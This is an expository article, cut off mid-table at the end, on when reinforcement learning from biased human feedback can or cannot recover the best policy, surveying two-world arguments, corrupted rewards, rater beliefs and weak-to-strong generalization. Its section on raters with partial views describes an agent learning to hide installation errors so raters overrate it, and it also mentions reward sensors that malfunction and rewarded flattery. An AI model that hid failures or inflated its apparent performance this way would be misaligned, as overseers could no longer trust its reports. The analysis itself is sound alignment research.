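The result may justify the usual way of training chatbots, in which developers optimise each answer as if the conversation ended with it. This shortcut is hard to justify if raters' preferences express immediate reward, but it is correct if they express regret, because the top-scoring answer is then also the best one for the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues found earlier that regret describes human preferences better than summed reward does, though they do not claim that it always describes them well. The argument also depends on raters correctly judging where an answer will lead. If a rater wrongly expects a flattering answer to help the conversation, that answer's fitted advantage will be too high, and choosing the answer with the highest advantage repeats the rater's mistake.

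## When can no amount of the same feedback reveal the best policy?

A bias is harmless if it is small enough or has the right pattern, but a learner can't tell from labels alone whether either condition holds. If two possible worlds produce the same labels but have different best policies, a learner that sees only the labels can't find out which world it is in.

### Two worlds with the same labels

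In the running example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Suppose the oracle scores them correctly, and call this the honest world. In the biased world, the true rewards are 0.4, 0.8 and 0, so B is the best answer, but the oracle overrates A by 0.4 and underrates B by 0.4.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward in the honest world | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| True reward in the biased world | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
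| Oracle's score in both worlds | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The oracle compares the same scores in both worlds, so it prefers A to B about 60% of the time in both, and its preference rate for each other pair is also the same in both. Any given set of labels is therefore as likely in one world as in the other. This holds even if the learner chooses its questions based on earlier labels, because each new question has the same chance of each reply in both worlds.

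Let p be the probability that the learner's final policy gives A, and suppose it otherwise gives B, since C is the worst answer in both worlds. This probability depends only on the labels and the algorithm's random choices, so it is the same in both worlds. The expected regret is 0.4(1 − p) in the honest world and 0.4p in the biased one. These add up to 0.4, so however many labels the learner gets, its expected regret is at least 0.2, or half the margin, in at least one of the worlds.

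With enough labels, a learner that follows the majority has no regret in the honest world and a regret of 0.4 in the biased one. A learner that ignores the labels and tosses a coin between A and B has a regret of 0.2 in both, and no algorithm can guarantee less.

The two margins need not be equal. The oracle that adds 0.7 to B for its length produces the same labels as an unbiased oracle would if B were worth 1.1. A learner with these labels can't tell whether A is better by 0.4 or B is better by 0.3. If it gives A four times in seven, its expected regret is at most about 0.17 whichever is true, which is the lowest guarantee possible.

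The usual checks on a reward model cannot distinguish the two worlds. If developers test the model on held-out labels from the same oracle, its accuracy will be the same in both. The labels also fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and contain no cycles, so checking them for contradictions will find none.

A learner may still have good reason to trust the oracle. If the learner starts out 90% confident that it is in the honest world, following the labels has an expected regret of 0.04, which may be acceptable. But every dataset is equally likely in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule the labels will never change that confidence.

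### A bound that shrinks with more queries

Gaikwad (2025) builds a similar pair of worlds in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* but derives a limit on learning that weakens as the learner asks more questions. If that limit were right, more feedback from a biased oracle would eventually solve the problem.

In this model, a share α of the prompts is "hard". The two worlds have the same true reward on all other prompts, but on hard prompts the better action in one world is the worse action in the other. The oracle favours the better action on hard prompts with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. On all other prompts, it favours each action with probability ½. The quantity γ is the true reward lost, averaged over all prompts, by using the policy that is best in the other world.

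Gaikwad's lower bound says that after n queries any learner has, in at least one of the worlds, an expected regret of at least

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε).

The paper also gives an upper bound for a learner with a "calibration oracle", which recognises hard prompts but does not identify the better action. The learner draws prompts at random, queries the preference oracle only about the hard ones and takes a majority vote. This supposedly reduces its regret to a target η after it has drawn an average of ln(γ/η) / (2αε²) prompts.

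With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound falls from about 0.17γ after 100 queries to 0.004γ after 1,000. The upper bound on regret is 0.01γ after the learner has drawn about 4,600 prompts. The learner queries the oracle only about the hard prompts, which number about 230.

A problem appears in the distribution of the labels for a hard prompt on which action X is better in the first world and action Y is better in the second.

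| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Truly better action | X | Y |
| Chance that the label is right | ½ + ε | ½ − ε |
| Chance that the label favours X | ½ + ε | 1 − (½ − ε) = ½ + ε |

The reward and the bias both reverse between the two worlds, so their effects on the oracle's labels cancel. With ε = 0.1, the oracle favours X 60% of the time in both worlds. Gaikwad's proof compares the probabilities ½ + ε and ½ − ε, but these are the chances that a label is right, and the learner does not observe whether a label is right.

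The lower bound is still valid, but it is far too weak, because it relies on an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the feedback in the two worlds, and that divergence is actually zero. If choosing the wrong world's policy gives a regret of γ in both worlds, then by the argument above, the regret in one of them is at least γ/2 however large n is.

The upper bound does not hold, because a majority of the 230 labels will almost certainly favour X in both worlds, and a learner that follows the majority loses the whole of γ in the second. A learner that knows which prompts are hard knows where the oracle may be biased, but not in which direction. The majority test would work only if the learner could see whether each label was right, and then one label on a hard prompt would be enough to reveal the better action and therefore the world.

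Another way to repair the proof is to let the oracle be right with probability ½ + ε in both worlds. The labels would then differ between the worlds, and both bounds would hold. But the bounds would apply to a noisy oracle that is right more often than not, and collecting more labels usually corrects for that kind of noise.

Gaikwad's paper, presented as a working draft, suggests estimating the oracle's bias from comparisons that someone has adjudicated separately, which would reveal the missing information about the bias's direction. A tool that flags hard prompts is still useful for choosing which comparisons to adjudicate. If hard prompts make up 5% of the total, checking only flagged prompts takes a twentieth as many checks as choosing prompts at random to cover the same number of hard ones.

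### When the oracle's total error is limited

A learner can do better if the oracle's errors are confined to a small part of its training. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how regret depends on the total amount of error. In each of K rounds, the learner's policy and a fixed reference policy each complete a task, and M sources judge which of them did better. An ideal oracle would prefer the learner's run with probability p\*ₖ in round k, while source m does so with probability pₖᵐ. For every source, the deviations must satisfy

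|p₁ᵐ − p\*₁| + |p₂ᵐ − p\*₂| + … + |p_Kᵐ − p\*_K| ≤ ω.

The budget ω limits the total deviation but not the size or direction of any single deviation. Regret, also in units of probability, is the shortfall in the learner's chance of beating the reference, as judged by the ideal oracle, summed over all rounds.

If the learner knows how its actions affect the state, the paper's algorithm has a regret of the order of

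√(K/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithms and factors for the number of parameters. The first term is the cost of random noise, which falls as more sources judge each round. The second is the cost of systematic error, and additional sources do not reduce it. If the learner must also discover how its actions affect the state, there is a further term of order √K. More sources don't shrink this one either, because they all judge the same run and add no new observations of the environment.

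The algorithm fits a model to the comparisons, giving each one less weight the more uncertain the learner was about it. A biased label distorts the fit most when few other labels address the same question, so the weights keep a few biased labels from having a large effect. The learner then tries the policy with the highest plausible chance of beating the reference. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance to set its weights and margins of uncertainty. If ω exceeds that limit, the only guarantee is that the regret cannot exceed K.

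Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on K, M and ω in the worst case. The part of the proof that concerns ω uses two worlds with two actions each. One action beats the reference with probability ½ + Δ and the other with probability ½, and the worlds differ in which action is better. Every label is a fair coin toss in both worlds, so the learner gets no information about which action is better. It therefore picks the worse action in half of the rounds, averaged over the two worlds. With K = 10,000 and ω = 500, Δ can be 0.05 without exceeding the budget, which gives an average regret of 5,000 × 0.05 = 250. The regret is proportional to ω even though the oracle only hides the difference between the actions and never favours the worse one.

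Ignoring the errors can make regret much larger than ω. One obvious method averages the labels from all sources, fits a model with equal weights, and allows only for random noise when estimating the model's uncertainty. Shi and colleagues give a case in which this method's regret is of order ω√K, or K if that is smaller. With 10,000 rounds, 100 sources and ω = 10, ω√K is 1,000, while √(K/M) + ω is 20. The biased labels shift the fitted model, and the margins of uncertainty can exclude the true model because they allow only for noise. The learner may then keep choosing a worse policy for many rounds. The proof treats the problem as a linear bandit with corrupted rewards and takes its main lower bound from earlier research on such bandits.

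### Why a constant bias exceeds any fixed budget

For average regret to vanish in the worst case, the budget ω must grow more slowly than the number of rounds K. A constant bias violates this condition. Suppose the reference policy always gives B and the learner always gives A. An ideal oracle prefers A 59.9% of the time, but the oracle that adds 0.7 to B's score prefers A only 42.6% of the time. This difference of 0.173 counts against the budget in every round, so ω must be at least 0.173K to cover this learner.

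The table divides both terms of the bound by the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Noise term, 1 source | Noise term, 100 sources | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.17 |

More rounds and more sources reduce the noise term but not the bias term. In this example, a learner that follows the labels ends up giving B, which beats the reference half the time, whereas A would beat it 59.9% of the time. The learner loses about 0.1 per round however long it trains, which is somewhat less than the bias term. The weighting scheme does not help, because with ω proportional to K its guarantee is no better than the naive method's.

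The favourable result may therefore not cover lasting differences between annotators, such as over how long an answer should be, even though Shi and colleagues partly motivate their budget with them. If a source always uses the same wrong score, and the learner can repeat a comparison on which that score goes wrong, the source's total deviation grows in proportion to K. The condition for vanishing regret fits errors that fade or become rare, such as those of raters who improve with training.

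Adding sources with the same bias does not help either. If a hundred raters all add 0.7 to B, the average chance of preferring A is still 42.6%, and the learner only becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

Combining sources with opposite biases can do better, depending on the mix. If half of the raters add 0.7 to B's score and the other half add 0.7 to A's, the average preference for A is about 59%, close to the unbiased 60%. But with 80 raters biased towards B and 20 towards A, the average falls to 49%, and B is again preferred. The raters' disagreement shows that some are wrong, but not which ones.

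### Corrupted rewards in a sequence of choices

The same difficulty arises when an agent receives numerical rewards instead of comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study a Markov decision process in which the agent observes a reward that may differ from the true one, depending on the state. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

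"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem for the case where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any true reward function can occur with any pattern of corruption. In that case, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards.

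Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.3 per step for baking cakes. If both observations are correct, the shower is better by 0.7. If the true rewards are instead 0 for the shower and 0.7 for baking, baking is better by the same amount. The robot observes the same rewards in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, and whatever it does, its regret is at least 0.35 per step in one of them.

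For the general proof, let G be the policy's expected total reward over t steps in the original world, and let H and L be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can achieve there. The policy's regret is H − G. Since the agent observes the same rewards in the mirror world, it behaves the same way and earns t − G. The best total in the mirror world is t − L, so the regret there is G − L. The two regrets add up to H − L, so at least one of them is at least (H − L)/2. Choosing the world in which H − L is largest gives the theorem.

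Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is not surprising, since unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore add assumptions that make the task much easier: only a few states are corrupt, many states have high rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also consider an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, as Bayes' rule prescribes.

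Even this agent can fail almost completely when the number of errors is limited but their size is not, and it can't tell which states are corrupt. Suppose ten states have true rewards from 0.1 to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt, though any of them could be. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one it believes is best. But the same observations could come from a world in which that state is really worth 0.1 and the state with the lowest observed reward is worth 1. Only these two states are corrupt in that world, so it satisfies the assumptions, and the agent loses 0.9 per step there forever.

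This is a worst-case result. An agent may do well on average if its prior accurately describes the likely kinds of corruption, but its success then comes from the prior, as with the learner that was 90% confident in its oracle.

Random choice can limit the loss without revealing which states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues discuss quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the options with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. Suppose that 50 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and at most two of them are corrupt. If the agent picks one of the 50 at random and stays there, the state has at least a 96% chance of being uncorrupted, so the expected true reward is at least 0.86. The best possible reward is 1, so the regret is at most 0.14 per step. An agent that takes the highest observed reward could get a true reward of 0. Quantilisation limits regret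 without identifying the best policy, and it works only when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor and it reports a high reward, no observation from any other state contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which also lets the agent learn about a state's reward while in another state. For example, a supervisor might evaluate situations the agent is not in, or the agent might learn what people value from stories.

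In the simplest example, there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states corrupts what the agent observes while it is there. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 (if the second state is corrupt), or 1 and 1 (if the first is). With decoupled feedback, the agent gets a report in each state on the rewards of both. If both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, they must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

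In this example, the ordinary agent is uncertain about the true reward but already knows a best policy, since the second state is at least as good as the first in all three cases. With a third state, the best policy can be uncertain too. Suppose an ordinary agent observes 0, 0.5 and 1 in three states, of which at most one is corrupt. If the third observation is correct, the third state is best, but if that state is really worth 0, the second is best. Reports on the third state from all three states would show which is best, because at least two of the reports must be correct.

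Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. Under the same condition, the average regret of their Bayesian agent goes to zero. With more than 2q reports and at most q errors, most reports are correct, and the correct ones all agree. When q = 1, three reports guarantee a correct majority. Two are enough if they agree, as in the example, but if they differ, the agent can't tell which is wrong.

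The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on what the report is about. That is plausible for a broken sensor but not for a rater who overrates long answers, because this rater will make the same mistake in any setting. Everitt and colleagues note that if every state is corrupt in a consistent way, the agent again cannot tell this apart from a world without corruption. In language-model training, decoupling might help when a chatbot has flattered a user, since later readers of the conversation were not the ones being flattered. It would not help if those readers liked the flattery too.

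### Information that separates the worlds

To tell the honest world from the biased one, a learner needs information that rules one of them out or is more likely in one than in the other. A limit on the size of the errors can be enough, but it has to come from somewhere other than the labels. The oracle scores A 0.4 higher than B, so by the earlier argument about margins, B cannot be better if the error in each score is below 0.2.

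Knowing the likely cause of a bias can also help, because it suggests comparisons that would have different results in the two worlds. For the oracle that may be adding 0.7 to B for its length, someone could shorten B to the length of A without changing its true reward. A biased oracle should then prefer A about 60% of the time, while an unbiased oracle that puts B at 1.1 should still prefer A only 43% of the time. The new labels come from the same oracle, but interpreting them this way assumes that length is the only possible cause of bias and that the shortened answer is as good as the original.

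A different source of feedback helps if there is reason to believe it doesn't share the oracle's errors. The most direct evidence is an audit, which judges responses according to the true objective. A correct comparison of A and B favours A in the honest world and B in the biased one, so a single comparison settles which is better for that prompt. Whether it is also evidence about other prompts depends on how the oracle's errors on different prompts are related.

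## Can a model of the mistakes undo them?

A learner with an exact model of an oracle's errors can subtract them. The oracle that adds 0.7 to B for its length produces proxy rewards of 0.8, 1.1 and 0 for A, B and C. Subtracting 0.7 from B's reward restores the true rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so A ranks first again and the biased labels lead to the best policy.

The correction can be somewhat wrong and still work. If the learner subtracts b from the score of the longer answer, B, then A wins when 1.1 − b is less than 0.8, so b must be more than 0.3. Subtracting too much does no harm on this prompt, but it can on a prompt where the longer answer is better. If the longer answer is worth 0.8 and the shorter one 0.4, the oracle scores them at 1.5 and 0.4, and the longer answer stays ahead only if b is less than 1.1. The learner therefore gets both prompts right if b differs from the true bonus,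 0.7, by less than the 0.4 margin between the answers' true values.

With the usual penalty, a leftover bias within this range still lowers the chance of A. If τ = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the chance falls from 98% to about 88%.

The learner cannot infer b from the labels, by the earlier argument about two worlds with the same labels. It needs either some correct labels or an assumption about the form of the mistakes.

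### Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a person's reward function from the person's behavior. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

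For every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward, because one planner produces π whatever the reward is. So even a learner that knows what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function. For example, if a person with the length bias answers the prompt with B, the only long answer, every row of the table explains this choice perfectly.

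| Rewards of A, B and C | How the person chooses | Best policy if this is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0 | Adds 0.7 for length, then takes the highest | A |
| 0, 0, 0 | Gives B whatever the rewards are | Any answer |
| 0, 1, 0 | Takes the highest | B |
| 0, −1, 0 | Takes the lowest | A or C |
| −0.8, −0.4, 0 | Reverses every sign, adds 0.7 for length, then takes the highest | C |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not lead the learner to the intended one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so a program for any compatible pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The pairs with rewards of 0, 1 or −1 for B and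 0 for the other answers are close to this minimum, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. The intended explanation also has to specify where the person's aims end and the biases begin, which they argue makes it more complex. The version with reversed signs adds only two minus signs, so it is about as complex as the intended one, but acting on it gives C, the worst answer.

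Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the intended explanation is the shortest. The argument assumes a "reasonable" language, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition, so Armstrong and Mindermann call their main propositions semi-formal. The part about reversed signs needs the weakest assumption, which is that the language can express a minus sign in a few symbols.

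They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot provide. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree on when someone is acting irrationally. A single assumption may not be enough. For example, a learner that assumes length has no value in itself can eventually reject explanations in which the reward favors or penalizes whatever the person does, because these assign different values to answers that differ only in length. It still cannot reject rewards of zero or the reversed rewards.

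### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how well a learner can do with such assumptions. They learned the bias instead of specifying it in advance, by training a differentiable planner (a neural network that turns a task and a reward function into actions) to imitate how the person plans. Two assumptions can make this possible. One is that the person plans almost optimally, so training can start from a near-optimal planner. The other is that the learner knows the true reward on some tasks and can learn the person's habits there, which amounts to having some correct labels.

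Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain. Better networks could reduce this loss, but the method would still need extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

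A bias can even be useful if the learner models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whatever the rewards are, so its behaviour contains no information about them. An optimistic person risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which reward is larger.

The length bias can be used in the same way to measure how much better one answer is than another. An errorless, unbiased oracle reveals only which of two answers, A and B, is better. Now suppose that the oracle adds exactly 0.1 to an answer's score for every 100 extra words, and that padding doesn't change the answer's true reward. If A and B start at the same length and the oracle switches from A to B once B has 400 words of padding, the learner can conclude that A is better by 0.4.

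### Oracles that see only part of what happened

Some mistakes come from missing information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider a rater who wants the right thing but sees only part of what the agent did. The rater forms a belief about which runs could lie behind the observations and scores them by

apparent return = sum over possible runs of (probability of the run, given what the rater sees) × (true return of the run).

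The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with apparent returns in place of true ones. If the same run always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited data learns the apparent return, up to a constant, and then maximises it.

In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. In a simple version, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Failure is worth −2 if the agent shows the error and −3 if it hides the error, because the fault is then harder to find. If no message appears, the agent has either done nothing or hidden a failure. A trusting rater thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely in this case, and a suspicious rater thinks it is 90% likely.

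| Agent's policy | True average | Average for the trusting rater | Average for the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| Installs and shows errors | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −1 | 0.35 | −0.85 |

The best policy is to do nothing, but neither rater's feedback teaches the agent that. The trusting rater's feedback rewards hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent appears to do better than the best policy because it makes the rater overestimate its performance more. The suspicious rater's feedback rewards a risky installation because it at least produces a message. This is overjustification, in which the agent lowers its true return to reduce the rater's underestimation of its performance. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent fills its output with needlessly long logs.

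Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises apparent value without being truly optimal must cause more overestimation or less underestimation, on average, than an optimal policy, or both. This is because apparent value equals true value plus average overestimation minus average underestimation. The policy's apparent value is at least as high as an optimal policy's, so differences in these errors must make up for its lower true value.

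Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates the two faults in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child told to clean the house might sweep dirt under the couch, or keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it. He stresses that the definitions do not require the agent to reason about the rater's beliefs. The agent can learn either behavior by trial and error, because training reinforces whatever looks good.

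### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

If developers know what the rater believes after each possible observation, they can fit the true returns instead of the apparent ones. Whether this works depends on how many different return functions would produce the same labels. Lang and colleagues prove that the labels determine the true return function up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity, which is the set of changes to the return function that average to zero under every belief the rater can hold.

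In the installation example, the trusting rater scores silence at −0.3. Let u be the value of doing nothing and h the value of a hidden failure. With success fixed at 1, the labels imply only that 0.9u + 0.1h = −0.3. The true values, 0 and −3, satisfy this equation, but so do −1 and 6, which would make hiding a failure the best possible outcome. The regret can therefore be arbitrarily large even though the developers know the rater's beliefs exactly.

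A second kind of observation can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a change in the disk's free space sometimes raises the rater's suspicion to 50%, and the rater then scores silence at −1.5. This adds the equation 0.5u + 0.5h = −1.5, and only u = 0 and h = −3 satisfy both equations. The developers can work out the value of a hidden failure, even though the rater never sees one directly, because the rater's two beliefs differ enough. A return is also a sum of rewards for individual states, so the developers can learn a state's reward from a run where the rater sees it clearly and apply it to runs where the rater doesn't.

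Small mistakes about the rater's beliefs don't always change which option comes out best. If the developers think the trusting rater's 10% is 20%, they infer values of 0.5 and −3.5, and doing nothing still comes out best. Lang and colleagues prove a robustness result and report proof-of-concept experiments in which modelling the rater's limited view improved performance. But the developers still have to find out what the rater believes, and they face the earlier problem again if they try to infer both beliefs and returns from the same choices.

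The problem would also disappear if the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. If the agent were known to hide errors, the rater would score its silence at −3, and if it were known to do nothing, at 0. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

### Raters with imperfect knowledge of the objective

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater's competence with two numbers, λ and β. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights θ, while the rater uses weights ϑ, drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ with standard deviation 1/λ. A larger λ means the rater knows the objective better. The rater compares runs by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score differences multiplied by β, which measures how deliberately the rater chooses. At β = 0 the choices are random,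 and for very large β the rater always picks the run that scores higher under ϑ.

A low λ produces a bias rather than the noise that a low β produces, because the same rater keeps using the same wrong weights. If A, B and C each have their own weight and λ is 2, the rater's weights have about a 29% chance of putting B above A.

Their algorithm starts from an existing set of comparisons and a prior over the reward and the environment. In each round it does the following:

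1. It draws two plausible models of the reward and the environment from its current beliefs.
2. It computes the best policy for each model and runs both policies.
3. It asks the rater which run was better and updates its beliefs.

For raters of fixed competence, the main theorem's bound on regret approaches zero in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, with a factor that shrinks exponentially as the initial dataset grows. The two-world argument shows that no such guarantee can hold for regret under the true reward if one rater's weights stay wrong. The proof counts a judgement as an error when the rater picks the run that scores lower by the rater's own weights. The result is therefore more plausible as a guarantee of finding the policy that this rater considers best, which approaches the truly best policy as λ grows.

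A learner that knows λ knows how far to trust the rater. With a low λ, it moves its estimate of the true weights away from the rater's and towards its prior. But if the prior treats A and B alike, this shrinks the estimated difference between them without reversing it, so the learner gives the same answer with less confidence.

Using several raters can help more, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that their method extends to this case. If 25 raters with λ = 2 have independent errors, averaging their weights has the same effect as raising λ to 10, and the chance that B comes out above A drops from 29% to about 0.2%. This assumes that the errors centre on the truth, which is false if all the raters overrate length.

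In two simulated control tasks, regret fell as the rater's λ and β rose and as the initial dataset grew. The practical version of the algorithm needs values for λ and β, so the experiments mainly show what a learner gains when it already has a good model of its rater.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

A person's mistakes may fade with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to act well. The person sees the true reward after each action, but the observer sees only the actions.

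Suppose first that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average regret per round goes to zero. If the person's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), an observer who always predicts that the person's last action is best has a total regret of at most 1 + f(T). With f(T) = √T, that is about 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds. In tasks with several states, the observer remembers the person's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

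The observer cannot recover the full reward function in this way. A person who gives A from the first round onwards has no regret whether A is worth 1 and the other answers 0, or all the answers are worth the same. The person behaves identically in both cases, so any observer must keep making large errors about the rewards in at least one of them. This matters if the situation changes. For example, if A becomes unavailable, an observer who knows only that A was best cannot tell whether B or C is better.

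An observer can learn more if the person keeps making mistakes of a known kind. In the alternative model, the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimated reward), and the person's estimates converge to the true rewards. With β = 1, the person eventually chooses A, B and C about 47%, 32% and 21% of the time. The natural logarithm of 47/32 is about 0.4, which is the true difference in reward between A and B. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can use the observed frequencies to estimate all the reward differences, with an average error that vanishes if the person learns fast enough and does not choose any action too rarely.

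Neither model covers a lasting bias. A person who permanently prefers long answers and keeps giving B loses 0.4 in every round, so the average regret never falls. In the model with probabilities, the person's estimates would never converge to the true rewards.

### Beliefs about what the learner can do

A rater who knows the objective and sees everything can still give misleading labels because of a wrong belief about the learner. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a poor one. Knox and colleagues' regret model assumes that raters judge each decision as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that raters judge each decision according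 to the policy they expect the agent to follow.

Let a safe arrival by the cliff road be worth 1, a crash −1 and the long road 0. A rater who expects the car to arrive safely 90% of the time values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained car arrives safely only 30% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.4, and following the rater's preference loses 0.4 compared with taking the long road.

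Dandekar and colleagues compare the rater's belief with an ideal belief, the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the given comparisons. If the values that the two beliefs assign to actions differ by at most δ, the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). The theorem assumes single-step comparisons, noiseless labels, and a policy that can choose freely in each state and follows every label.

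They also ran an experiment in a small grid world with a cliff, where the agent made random moves at a fixed rate and simulated raters assumed various rates. When half of the agent's moves were random, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed a perfect agent. But when 10% of moves were random, raters who assumed a perfect agent did better than those who knew the true rate, at 3.11 against 1.47.

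Such beliefs also affect real raters' answers. In a driving simulator study, participants watched a video of the car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. They then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with very high confidence. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the no-video group. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's known limits and regularly showing them its current behaviour, to correct the belief before it affects the labels.

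### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to identify biased labels one at a time. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as giving too much weight to the first piece of information. The reward model then uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a separate β for each label:

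β = σ(k(t − D)),

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. A label with a low β has little influence on the fitted rewards.

For a single pair of answers, the proxy ranks the correct answer higher if the β values of the correct labels add up to more than those of the biased labels. With three biased labels for every correct one, the average β of the correct labels must be more than three times that of the biased labels, so using the same β for every label cannot work.

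The experiments fit this calculation. Horter and colleagues used a dataset of about 29,000 test cases on cognitive biases and made three quarters of the training labels favour the biased answer. With a fixed β, the trained model chose the correct answer about 1.8% of the time. With a variable β, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training. It still chose correctly 53.5% of the time when there were five biased labels for every correct one.

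The information needed for this comes from the model that judges the labels. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the model's judgements were backwards, then reversed those judgements. They chose k and t using validation data with known correct answers. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with training at a fixed β. For the four types it recognised with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point.

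Reweighting the labels is closely related to subtracting a bonus. The oracle that adds 0.7 for length prefers B to A by about 1.35 to 1, so labels for A need more than 1.35 times the weight of labels for B. On the earlier prompt where the longer answer is better, the same oracle prefers it by 3 to 1, so labels for the shorter answer must have less than 3 times the weight. The logarithms of 1.35 and 3 are 0.3 and 1.1, the same limits as for b. A weight above 3 would overcorrect on that prompt. The main experiments could not detect this kind of error because every pair consisted of a correct answer and a biased one, so the answer that looked biased was never correct.

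## Can a capable learner do better than its mistaken supervisor without correction?

A learner can be more accurate than the labels it trains on if it already represents the right concept and cannot easily fit the supervisor's errors. For example, a language model trained on a lot of text may distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones better than the oracle does. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing distinctions is relevant. This does not require modeling the oracle's mistakes, but the information that makes up for them has to come from the learner's earlier training.

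### Strong students of weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started this line of research at OpenAI by using a small language model as the mistaken supervisor and a large one as its student. The experiment has three steps:

1. The small model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy afterwards is the weak performance.
2. The small model labels new examples, and the large model trains on these labels, errors included.
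3. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero. The supervisor's errors are systematic because it always gives the same example the same label.

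The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training |
|---|---|
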